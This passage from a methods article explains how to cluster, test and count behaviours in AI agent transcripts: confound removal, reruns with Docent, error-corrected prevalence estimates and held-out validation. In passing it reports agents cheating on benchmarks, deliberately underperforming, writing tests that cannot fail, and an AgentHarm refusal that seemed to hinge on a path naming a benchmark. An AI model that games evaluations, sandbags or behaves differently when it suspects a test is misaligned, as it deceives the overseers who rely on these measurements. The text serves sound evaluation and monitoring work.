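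Masking can't remove the task's influence on behavior, and that influence was the main pattern in Dar's similarity figures. Masking can also hide evidence. If an agent opened the wrong file because two files had similar names, the placeholders would hide the reason. In the AgentHarm case described below, the wording of a file path seems to have changed whether the agent refused.

An analyst can go further by comparing runs within each task, either clustering each task separately or subtracting the task's mean embedding, as in the four-run example. Both methods need several runs per task, since the mean of two or three runs depends heavily on chance, and subtracting the mean of a single run leaves a zero vector.

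The subtraction also removes any behavior that depends entirely on the task. Suppose both date runs had run their tests and both payment runs had skipped them, so that the embeddings were (0, 0), (0, 0), (3, 1) and (3, 1). The subtraction would put all four at (0, 0) and erase the difference in testing. Some important faults affect every run of a task in this way. For example, two of InterCode's hacking tasks required the agent to look at an image, which its scaffold didn't allow, so comparing runs within either task would not have revealed the problem.

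### Removing known confounders from embeddings

If every text has a label for its confounder, a program can remove that information from the embeddings themselves. Fan and colleagues did this with a method from *LEACE* (2023). If X is an embedding and C is the label, such as the source or language of the text, the method looks for a matrix P that minimizes

E|PX − X|², subject to Cov(PX, C) = 0

The first part keeps the change to the embeddings as small as possible. The condition requires the new embeddings to have no linear relationship with the label. In the four-run example, only the first number varies with the task, so the method would make that number the same for all four runs and leave the second unchanged.

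Fan and colleagues tested ten embedding models on texts with known topics. They clustered the texts with k-means before and after removing information about the source. They used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the clusters matched the topics. For the court summaries, they measured how often a search with one summary ranked its translation first. The table gives some of the results.

| Texts | Embedding model | Measure | Before | After |
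|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and newspaper articles | GIST-small | Adjusted Rand index | 0.171 | 0.328 |
| Executive orders and newspaper articles | E5-small | Adjusted Rand index | 0.099 | 0.101 |
| Bills, orders and newspaper articles | MiniLM | Adjusted Rand index | 0.096 | 0.205 |
| German and Italian court summaries | E5-large | Translation ranked first | 17.5% | 82.6% |

The method greatly improved the clusters of court summaries, but they still matched the topics only loosely. It did not worsen results on unrelated search tests. It worked best when the unwanted feature accounted for a large share of the variation in the embeddings.

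Agent runs present several difficulties for this method:

- **Unknown confounders:** the analyst needs a label for every run, and confounders that nobody has labeled remain.
- **Too many categories:** removing the source of news articles didn't help when they came from dozens of outlets with only a few articles each. Benchmark tasks are often similar. Removing 500 task labels could eliminate up to 499 independent directions from an embedding of 768 numbers. Removing the 12 software projects in SWE-bench Verified would eliminate at most 11.
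- **Lost content:** if a behavior is more common in some tasks, removing the task may remove part of the behavior too.
- **Nonlinear traces:** the method guarantees only that a linear classifier can't recover the label, so more complex traces of the task may remain.

Fan and colleagues suggest merging similar sources into broader categories when there are too many. For agents, that would mean removing the project or the type of task rather than each task. They also note that an earlier study had mixed results when it removed language from search embeddings, perhaps because it compared short queries with long documents. Searching a collection of runs with a one-sentence question may have the same problem.

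### Matching failed runs with successful ones

An analyst can also pair each failed run with a successful run on the same task and look for where they diverge. Transluce recommends this to find out why a new model scores lower than an old one. In its sample instructions, Transluce tells the coding agent to find tasks where the new model does worse, compare the new model's failures on those tasks with the old model's successes, and check whether avoiding those failures mattered to the old model's success. The last check matters because many differences between two runs don't affect the result.

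Matching works only for tasks that have both successful and failed runs. In SWE-bench Verified, it would exclude the 55 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved and the 29 that all of them solved. The unsolved tasks are often the ones a developer most wants to understand.

Runs that match closely on task and length can still differ greatly in other ways. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two SWE-agent runs on the same one-line bug, with 37 and 36 steps. The first agent made one edit and succeeded, while the second edited repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and failed. The first agent used Claude 4 Sonnet, from 2025, and the second used GPT-4, from 2023, so the difference in models, rather than the repeated editing itself, may explain the failure.

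Two attempts by the same agent make a better pair because they share the model, scaffold and task. But one attempt may already be going better than the other when the behavior occurs. For example, an agent that hasn't found the bug may never have a repair to test, so testing would be more common in successful runs even if it never changed the result.

### Why only an intervention establishes a cause

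Clusters often form around the most visible sign of a failure, which may appear long after the cause. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench runs by agents using seven models from 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked each one. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7, but visible evidence of the error typically appeared only around step 16. The researchers also point out that the same visible error can have very different causes, so a cluster of runs with identical error messages can mix several causes.

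These labels still depend on people judging, in hindsight, which error was decisive. An **intervention** tests such a judgment by changing one thing in a run or its environment, then rerunning it to see whether the outcome changes. The following example, which uses invented numbers, shows why this can give a different answer from comparing existing runs.

| | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks |
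|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped tests | 16 of 80 passed | 16 of 20 passed | 32 of 100 passed |
| Ran tests | 4 of 20 passed | 64 of 80 passed | 68 of 100 passed |

Overall, the runs with tests passed more than twice as often as those without. But agents passed 20% of the 100 hard runs and 80% of the 100 easy ones whether or not they tested. If the scaffold forced every agent to run the tests, the total would stay at 100 passes out of 200.

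Comparing runs within each level of difficulty shows the same thing in this example, because difficulty is the only confounder. A real collection may have other confounders that nobody has recorded, such as how well the agent understood the bug. An analyst can infer a cause from existing runs by assuming that no such confounder remains, but those runs can't confirm the assumption. An intervention avoids this assumption because the analyst decides whether the tests run, regardless of how hard the task is or how well the attempt has been going.

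### What a rerun can leave confounded

Agents don't give the same result every time, so one successful rerun after a change proves little. If an agent normally solves a task 30% of the time, a single rerun has a 30% chance of success even if the change does nothing. Over five reruns, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Narayanan (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argues for measuring consistency across runs separately from accuracy. Among 15 models tested on two benchmarks, recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

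Analysts therefore need to rerun both the changed and the unchanged version several times. This also guards against a selection effect. If someone picks only failed runs, some will succeed on a second attempt even without the change, so the change will seem to have helped.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) locates where a run went wrong by continuing it many times from different points and finding the step after which the chance of success falls. In 47 coding runs, the median decisive step came 28% of the way through. Four runs lost the task within the first five steps. Seven showed no explicit sign of failure after the first edit, so a search for error messages at that stage would have missed them.

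This approach requires many continuations, because even if 16 out of 32 succeed, the true rate could easily be 17 percentage points higher or lower. Only 13 of the 47 runs had at least 32 continuations at both ends of the study's estimate of the decisive step. Finding the decisive step also doesn't fully explain the failure, because one step can contain a wrong assumption, a bad search and a bad edit.

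A change can also have more than one effect. If an agent succeeds after someone suggests checking the number format, the suggestion may have supplied missing knowledge or just made the agent try again more carefully. Rerunning the agent with an equally long but unhelpful suggestion would help distinguish these effects.

### Docent's reruns: InterCode and AgentHarm

Transluce's Docent can save the state of an agent's computer and resume from there after a person edits the run. *Introducing Docent* includes one of the clearest examples of a cluster that led to an intervention. The researchers clustered the reasons the November 2024 version of GPT-4o got stuck on InterCode. Many involved missing programs, so they clustered those to see which programs the agent had tried to use. The resulting repairs raised the solve rate from 68.6% to 78%.

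The benchmark had 79 tasks with five attempts each, or 395 runs. A gain of 9.4 percentage points is about three times the standard error for two groups of that size, so it probably wasn't due to chance. The gain is good evidence that the environment had been limiting the agent's performance.

The rerun doesn't show which repair mattered more, because the researchers added 14 packages and network access at the same time. Their summary attributes the gain to the packages, but at least one task had failed because the agent couldn't download a file it needed. They could have separated the effects by running the benchmark once with only the packages and once with only network access.

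Another InterCode task shows how an intervention can rule out an apparent cause. The agent had to find text hidden in a file system and struggled to mount (open) the file system. The researchers suggested a tool that fixed the mounting problem, but the solve rate didn't improve. The agent also had to examine unused space near a suspicious file, and it succeeded once the researchers hinted at that. A cluster called "failed to mount the file system" would have described the run accurately without identifying what was enough for the agent to succeed.

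The AgentHarm case involved a much smaller change. AgentHarm tests whether agents help with harmful requests, and in this case the request was for a Claude model available in early 2025 to plagiarize a short story. The model tried to open a missing file, and the error message contained the path "benchmark/harmful_tools/". The model then refused. When the researchers changed the path to "tools/", it no longer refused.

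The edit did not change the request, so the path plausibly caused the refusal. But the edit removed both "benchmark" and "harmful" from the path. "Benchmark" could have led the model to treat the request as a test, while "harmful" could have made the request seem more objectionable. *Introducing Docent* emphasizes the first explanation. Rerunning with "benchmark/tools/" and "harmful_tools/", each enough times to rule out chance, would help decide between the two explanations.

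### Time-outs on Terminal-Bench

The Terminal-Bench case had a convincing explanation but no comparable intervention. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points lower than GPT-5 Codex. In the analysis published by 3Blue1Brown, Transluce attributed the gap to time-outs, which occurred in 49% of GPT-5.1 Codex's runs and 29% of GPT-5 Codex's. Both models date from late 2025, and their instructions never mentioned a time limit.

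This is plausible because the newer model had 20 percentage points more time-outs, and the 6.5-point gap would close if about a third of those extra runs would have passed with more time. Transluce also compared failed and successful runs on the same tasks, so a different mix of tasks is an unlikely explanation.

But a time-out can be a symptom of another problem. An agent that has misunderstood a task may keep trying until its time runs out, and extra time wouldn't help it. Rerunning the newer model with a longer limit would test this directly, and the older model should be rerun too because it might also gain. If the gap closed, the time limit would be the cause, and if it remained, the newer model would have some other weakness.

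Dar has a similar untested explanation for runs that reached their step limit. These runs contained two to three times the usual share of searches for where the code defines a name, and he suggests improving the search tool. But the agents might have searched more because they were already stuck. Rerunning them with a better search tool would show whether the tool was the problem.

Terminal-Bench has since changed its limits. For version 4.0, it ran its tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they needed, then chose limits that wouldn't affect the scores. This version has fewer time-outs and errors than 3.0. The new limits should make later comparisons more reliable, but they don't settle the earlier one, because the tasks also changed.

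### Google's AQuA

According to InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA)* (November 2026), AQuA analyzes sessions from live agents, verifies recurring failure patterns and looks for their causes by comparing them with the source code that was running at the time. The code can suggest a cause that isn't visible in the transcript, such as a missing instruction.

Developers then changed the agent's prompt and replayed 32 sessions:

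| Failure | Sessions before | Sessions after |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing seat selection | 15 | 2 |
| Omitting dietary preferences | 7 | 0 |

Both drops would be unlikely by chance. If the changes had made no difference and each session were independent, all seven dietary omissions would fall in the first set of 32 about once in 185 times. This calculation doesn't account for how the sessions were selected. If the developers had picked sessions because they contained these failures, some improvement would be expected even if the changes did nothing. Replaying the same sessions with the old prompt would show how much.

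The replay is good evidence that the new prompt reduced both failures, but weaker evidence about what caused them. A firm instruction to ask about seats could help whether the cause was a missing instruction, a confusing tool description, or an overlong conversation history. To test a particular cause, the developers would have to change only that factor and replay the sessions. They would also need to check whether customers completed their bookings, since an agent can ask every required question and still book the wrong flight.

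## How common a behavior is and what the search missed

An intervention can show that a fault matters, but a developer choosing between two repairs also needs to know how many runs each fault affects. Cluster size is a poor guide because k-means includes runs that don't belong, HDBSCAN and Clio leave some runs out, and any of these methods can split one behavior across several clusters. To estimate **prevalence**, the share of runs that show a behavior, an analyst has to judge runs against a description of the behavior and then allow for wrong judgments.

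### Correcting for false alarms and misses

Suppose a language model applies a rubric for unchecked success claims to 10,000 runs and flags 600 of them, or 6%. The true share depends on two properties of this detector. **Sensitivity**, which earlier sections called recall, is the share of runs with the behavior that the detector flags. **Specificity** is the share of runs without the behavior that it leaves alone. The flagged share q combines the real cases it catches with its false alarms:

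q = se × p + (1 − sp) × (1 − p)

Here p is the prevalence, se the sensitivity and sp the specificity. Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that grade other models:

p = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, p is 0.03 / 0.77, or about 3.9%.

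| | Has the behavior | Doesn't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 312 | 288 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 78 | 9,322 | 9,400 |
| Total | 390 | 9,610 | 10,000 |

The detector's **precision**, the share of flagged runs that are real cases, is 312 / 600, or 52%. Almost half the flagged runs are false alarms, even though the detector correctly leaves 97% of ordinary runs unflagged, because ordinary runs outnumber real cases by about 25 to 1. Precision also changes with prevalence. The same detector would reach 87% if a fifth of the runs had the behavior, and 12% if one in 200 did, so precision measured on one collection is a poor guide to precision on another.

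Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge tends to overstate low rates and understate high ones. For this detector, the two kinds of error cancel at a rate of 13%. This complicates the common practice of reporting a measured rate as a lower bound. For example, *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, reports cheating in 15.4% of the failed runs it analyzed and calls this a lower bound because its judge may miss cheating that leaves no recognizable trace. That is true only if the judge's false alarms are fewer than its misses.

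### Measured error rates

Some published checks measure only precision. Kapoor and colleagues read a sample of the logs that Docent had flagged, which can reveal false alarms but not misses. Measuring sensitivity requires labeled runs that the detector didn't pick. METR (2025) had no such set when it began using language models to monitor its evaluations, so it built MALT, a collection of hand-reviewed runs that includes cheating, deliberate underperformance and confirmed harmless behavior.

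Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, measured both error rates. They wrote scanners for four kinds of benchmark flaw, froze the prompts, and compared the results with human grades on tasks they hadn't used during development. The precision figures below are approximate, calculated from the published F1 scores and sensitivities.

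| Flaw | Scanning model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could see the answer | GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 39% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 62% |
| Answer was easy to guess | GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 61% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 70% |
| Answer format was unclear | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 38% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 31% |
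| Tools were broken | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 17% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 12% |

These scores are far below the F1 of 0.998 for the refusal scanner that Dubois and colleagues built. Refusals are fairly easy to recognize from a transcript, but a scanner can't tell whether a tool is broken without knowing what the benchmark's designers intended. Failed commands are common in agent runs, and CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, leaves software packages uninstalled on purpose. Counting a run when either model flagged it raised sensitivity for unclear formats to 0.61, with a specificity of 0.87. That is a sensible trade-off if people will read the flagged runs anyway.

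The true sensitivities may be lower still, because the human graders could see the scanners' output. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used a similar labeling form, acknowledges that showing people the model's verdict pulls them toward it, and Dubois and colleagues advise hiding the verdict.

A detector can also put a problem in the wrong category. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automatic quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 defects. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and did not use the scores from a language-model judge. In a set of 220 conversations, that judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart,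 and 113 of those were filed under "brand voice" because the rubric's only other categories were intent and personalization. Counts by category would therefore have suggested a problem with the agent's tone.

A query can count a behavior exactly, without a judgment about each run, if the behavior is defined entirely by events in the log. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) describes ProcGrep, a search tool that matches sequences of recorded events, such as an edit with no later test run. The definition still may not capture what the analyst meant.

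### Estimating the error rates from hand-labeled runs

The simplest way to estimate a detector's error rates is to have people label a random sample of runs without seeing the detector's results. At a prevalence of 3.9%, however, 300 random runs would contain only about twelve real cases, too few to measure sensitivity well. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 100 confirmed cases would give a usable estimate. Even at a prevalence of 10%, people would have to read about 1,000 random runs to find that many.

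Sampling flagged and unflagged runs separately takes less reading. Suppose people label 100 of the 600 flagged runs and 100 of the 9,400 unflagged ones. Each flagged run in the sample then represents 6 runs, and each unflagged one represents 94. If 52 of the flagged runs and one of the unflagged runs show the behavior, the estimate is 312 cases caught and 94 missed, a sensitivity of 77%. With no missed cases in the sample, the estimated sensitivity would be 100%, and with two it would be 62%. Because one unflagged run can change the result this much, most of the reading should go into the unflagged runs. Mohl and colleagues sampled this way, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged runs per benchmark, and still fell short of 100 confirmed cases.

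The same labels give the prevalence directly as (312 + 94) / 10,000, or 4.1%. The Rogan-Gladen correction is more useful for applying known error rates to a new, unlabeled collection. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction's uncertainty on the assumption that the labeled sample and the new collection are independent, so attempts at the same task shouldn't appear in both.

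Uncertainty in the error rates carries over into the corrected figure. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + p² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

where n is the number of runs scanned, m₀ the number of labeled runs without the behavior, and m₁ the number with it. Suppose the error rates in the example came from 200 runs without the behavior and 100 with it. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.9% to 6.9%. Specificity accounts for 94% of the variance, so scanning another 10,000 runs would hardly help, while labeling 2,000 ordinary runs instead of 200 would narrow the interval to between 2.7% and 5.1%. Dubois and colleagues list the right size for a validation set as an open question. For a single prevalence, at least, this formula gives an answer once the analyst decides how wide an interval is acceptable.

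The formula assumes that runs are independent, but ten attempts at the same task are not. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers. It draws 82 papers at random with replacement, redraws the detector's error rates, recomputes the corrected prevalence, and repeats this 10,000 times. The spread of the results gives the interval. For agent runs, the analyst would resample whole tasks.

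The correction fails when the flagged share is close to the false-alarm rate. If the detector in the example had flagged 2% of runs, the corrected prevalence would be −1.3%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative. The problem is worse when a detector flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero or less whatever the true prevalence is. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with their gate, which missed 23 defects.

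### When a search finds nothing

A person who reads 500 random runs will probably not come across a behavior that occurs in one run out of 1,000. The chance of at least one sighting is

1 − 0.999^500 = 0.39

Finding no examples of a behavior in a sample still limits how common it can be. If the behavior occurred in 0.6% of runs, a sample of 500 would miss it only about 5% of the time (0.994^500 ≈ 0.05), so rates above about 0.6% are implausible. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs sampled.

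Both calculations assume that the reader recognizes every case. If the reader recognizes only a fraction se of cases (its sensitivity), the limit rises to 3 / (n × se). Mohl and colleagues use this to calculate how many clean transcripts it takes to rule out a flaw rate of 5%. They assume a sensitivity of 80% for people and 50% for scanners, which gives 3 / (0.05 × 0.8) = 75 transcripts for people and 3 / (0.05 × 0.5) = 120 for scanners. Some of their own scanners would need more than 120. The one that caught 17% of broken tools, for example, would need about 350.

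The calculations also assume independent runs, and repeated attempts weaken them considerably. Say the 500 runs are ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, and a fault affects either every attempt at a task or none. The reader has then really checked 50 things. The chance of seeing a fault that affects one task in 1,000 falls from 39% to 5%, and the limit after finding nothing rises from 0.6% to about 6%. Most faults lie somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by a design effect,

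1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the 500 runs are worth about 135 independent ones, and the limit is 2.2%. Reading one attempt at each of 500 tasks would be a much better use of the same time.

### Failure types nobody has seen yet

The limits above concern a behavior that someone can describe. Discovery raises a harder question, which is how much remains that nobody has described. Alan Turing worked out an answer while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good later published it. If a sample of n items contains f₁ types that occur exactly once, then

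chance that the next item is a new type ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose analysts sort 400 failed runs into types, and 12 of the types have only one run each. The Good-Turing estimate is 12 / 400, so the next failed run has about a 3% chance of showing a new type. The reasoning is that any of the 400 runs could have arrived last, and the last run would have shown a new type in exactly the 12 cases where no other run shared its type.

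*STADS* (2018) brought this estimate to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. It helps security researchers decide when further testing is unlikely to find anything new, and it requires no assumption about how common each type is. But *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns that the estimate varies a lot in small samples. With 12 one-off types, chance alone could easily shift the count by six or seven, so the true figure could be from about 1.5% to 5%. The estimate also doesn't show how many types remain unseen or whether any of them is dangerous.

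The result depends on how narrowly the types are defined. Broad categories such as "poor planning" absorb new failures and push the estimate toward zero, while a model that gives the same failure two different names creates false one-off types and raises the estimate. A taxonomy built with a minimum cluster size has no one-off types, so the formula would give 0% for any collection, however many new failures were still to come.

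Repeated runs of the same task also make the estimated chance of a new failure type too low. Suppose the 400 failed runs are ten attempts at each of 40 tasks, and 12 of the failure types each occur in all ten attempts at one task and nowhere else. No type occurs in exactly one run, so the estimate is 0%. But 12 of the 40 tasks had a failure type found in no other task, which suggests a 30% chance that the next task will produce a new one.

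Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady (2026) prove in *Next-token functional estimation* that this kind of dependence can make Good-Turing wrong by an amount that doesn't shrink as the sample grows. They studied sequences in which neighboring items resemble each other, so each item looks less surprising than a truly new one would. Their remedy is to leave out a window of items, starting with the one in question, and then check whether its type occurs in the rest. The natural equivalent for agent runs is to leave out all attempts at the same task, though this is an adaptation, because their proofs cover sequences in time order. In the example, 120 of the 400 runs have a type that appears in no other task, which again gives 30%.

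Even a corrected estimate applies only to failures like those in the sample. A new model or a new kind of task can produce failures that the old sample did not indicate.

### Testing a pattern on runs that didn't suggest it

Clustering gives an analyst many patterns to test, and some will look meaningful by chance. Suppose an analyst has 40 clusters and tests whether an old and a new model differ in how often their runs fall into each one. If the models don't differ, testing at the 5% level will produce two false positives on average (40 × 0.05), and, if the tests are independent, there is an 87% chance of at least one. A stricter threshold, such as 0.05 / 40, controls the risk of false positives as long as the analyst counts every test, including the abandoned ones.

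A stricter threshold doesn't help when an analyst tests a hypothesis on the same data that shaped it. In the earlier example where k-means cut the numbers from 1 to 10 in half, a t-test would find that the halves differ, with a p-value of about 0.001, because k-means put the small numbers in one half and the large numbers in the other. Something similar happens when an analyst notices that five failed runs share an odd behavior, writes a rubric to fit those five, and counts matches in the same collection. The analyst is then counting the five runs that prompted the idea as evidence for it.

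The remedy is to use separate runs for discovery and testing:

1. Divide the tasks at random into two parts, and keep all attempts at a task together.
2. Cluster the first part, write the rubrics, and choose a few comparisons to test.
3. Freeze the cluster centers, rubrics and comparisons.
4. Apply them to the second part without clustering it again.

If the analyst tests only five of the 40 patterns on the second part, the expected number of false differences is 0.25. Dividing by task matters because attempts at the same task share its quirks. If one task has a misleading error message and its attempts are in both parts, the resulting pattern will appear in both and look like a general habit of the agent. The final test should also treat attempts at the same task as related. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), which compares several agents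 on the same questions, does this by computing standard errors over questions instead of single runs.

Some projects already use separate data for the two stages. *TraceDance* built its benchmark only from sessions outside the set it had reserved for discovery. Mohl and colleagues developed their scanners on some tasks from CORE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, then tested them on other tasks from those benchmarks and on three benchmarks they hadn't used in development. Testing on a new benchmark is stricter than testing on new tasks from a familiar one, because a rubric can depend on the conventions of the benchmark it was developed on.

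Splitting the data makes rare faults harder to detect. If a fault occurs in 20 of 2,000 runs, each half will contain about ten, which may be too few to discover the fault in the first half or confirm it in the second. Analysts can avoid this by collecting new runs after the discovery stage, which is often easy for benchmarks. A pattern that isn't confirmed in the second half may still be real, but once the analyst revises the rubric to fit those runs, they can't be used as a test again.

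### Old categories and new models

A fixed taxonomy keeps counts comparable over time, but Dar warns that agents' behavior can change in ways the taxonomy doesn't capture. For example, a new model might stop skipping tests and start writing tests that can't fail. The "skipped tests" category would shrink, the new tests would probably be counted as ordinary testing, and the chart would show an improvement.

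A growing share of unassigned steps, more entries under "other", or a longer average distance to the nearest cluster center can be an early sign that the categories fit less well. These measurements may not catch the tests that can't fail, because those look so much like real ones. To find them, someone has to read a random sample of the new model's runs without the old list at hand.

The detector's accuracy can change too, even if the behavior doesn't. Suppose the new model makes unchecked claims in 3.9% of runs, as the old one did, but words them differently, so the detector's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.40. The detector will then flag 4.4% of runs. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives 1.9%, so the behavior seems to have halved.

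Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found differences of this size. He had language models grade two other models' answers to exam questions and measured the graders by se + sp − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5. The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by this quantity, so a small value magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. In one case, using the same error rates for both models gave a confident result that favored the wrong model. Exam answers are much shorter than agent runs, but nothing suggests that graders are more consistent on long transcripts. It is safer to label a sample from each model before comparing them. Dubois and colleagues also advise revalidating a scanner whenever its underlying model changes.

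To compare an old and a new model fairly, an analyst can run discovery again on the new model's runs, add any new categories to the old list, and apply the combined list to both sets of runs. This means paying to scan the old runs again. Without the second scan, a behavior that both models share, but that nobody noticed until the new one arrived, would be counted only for the new model.
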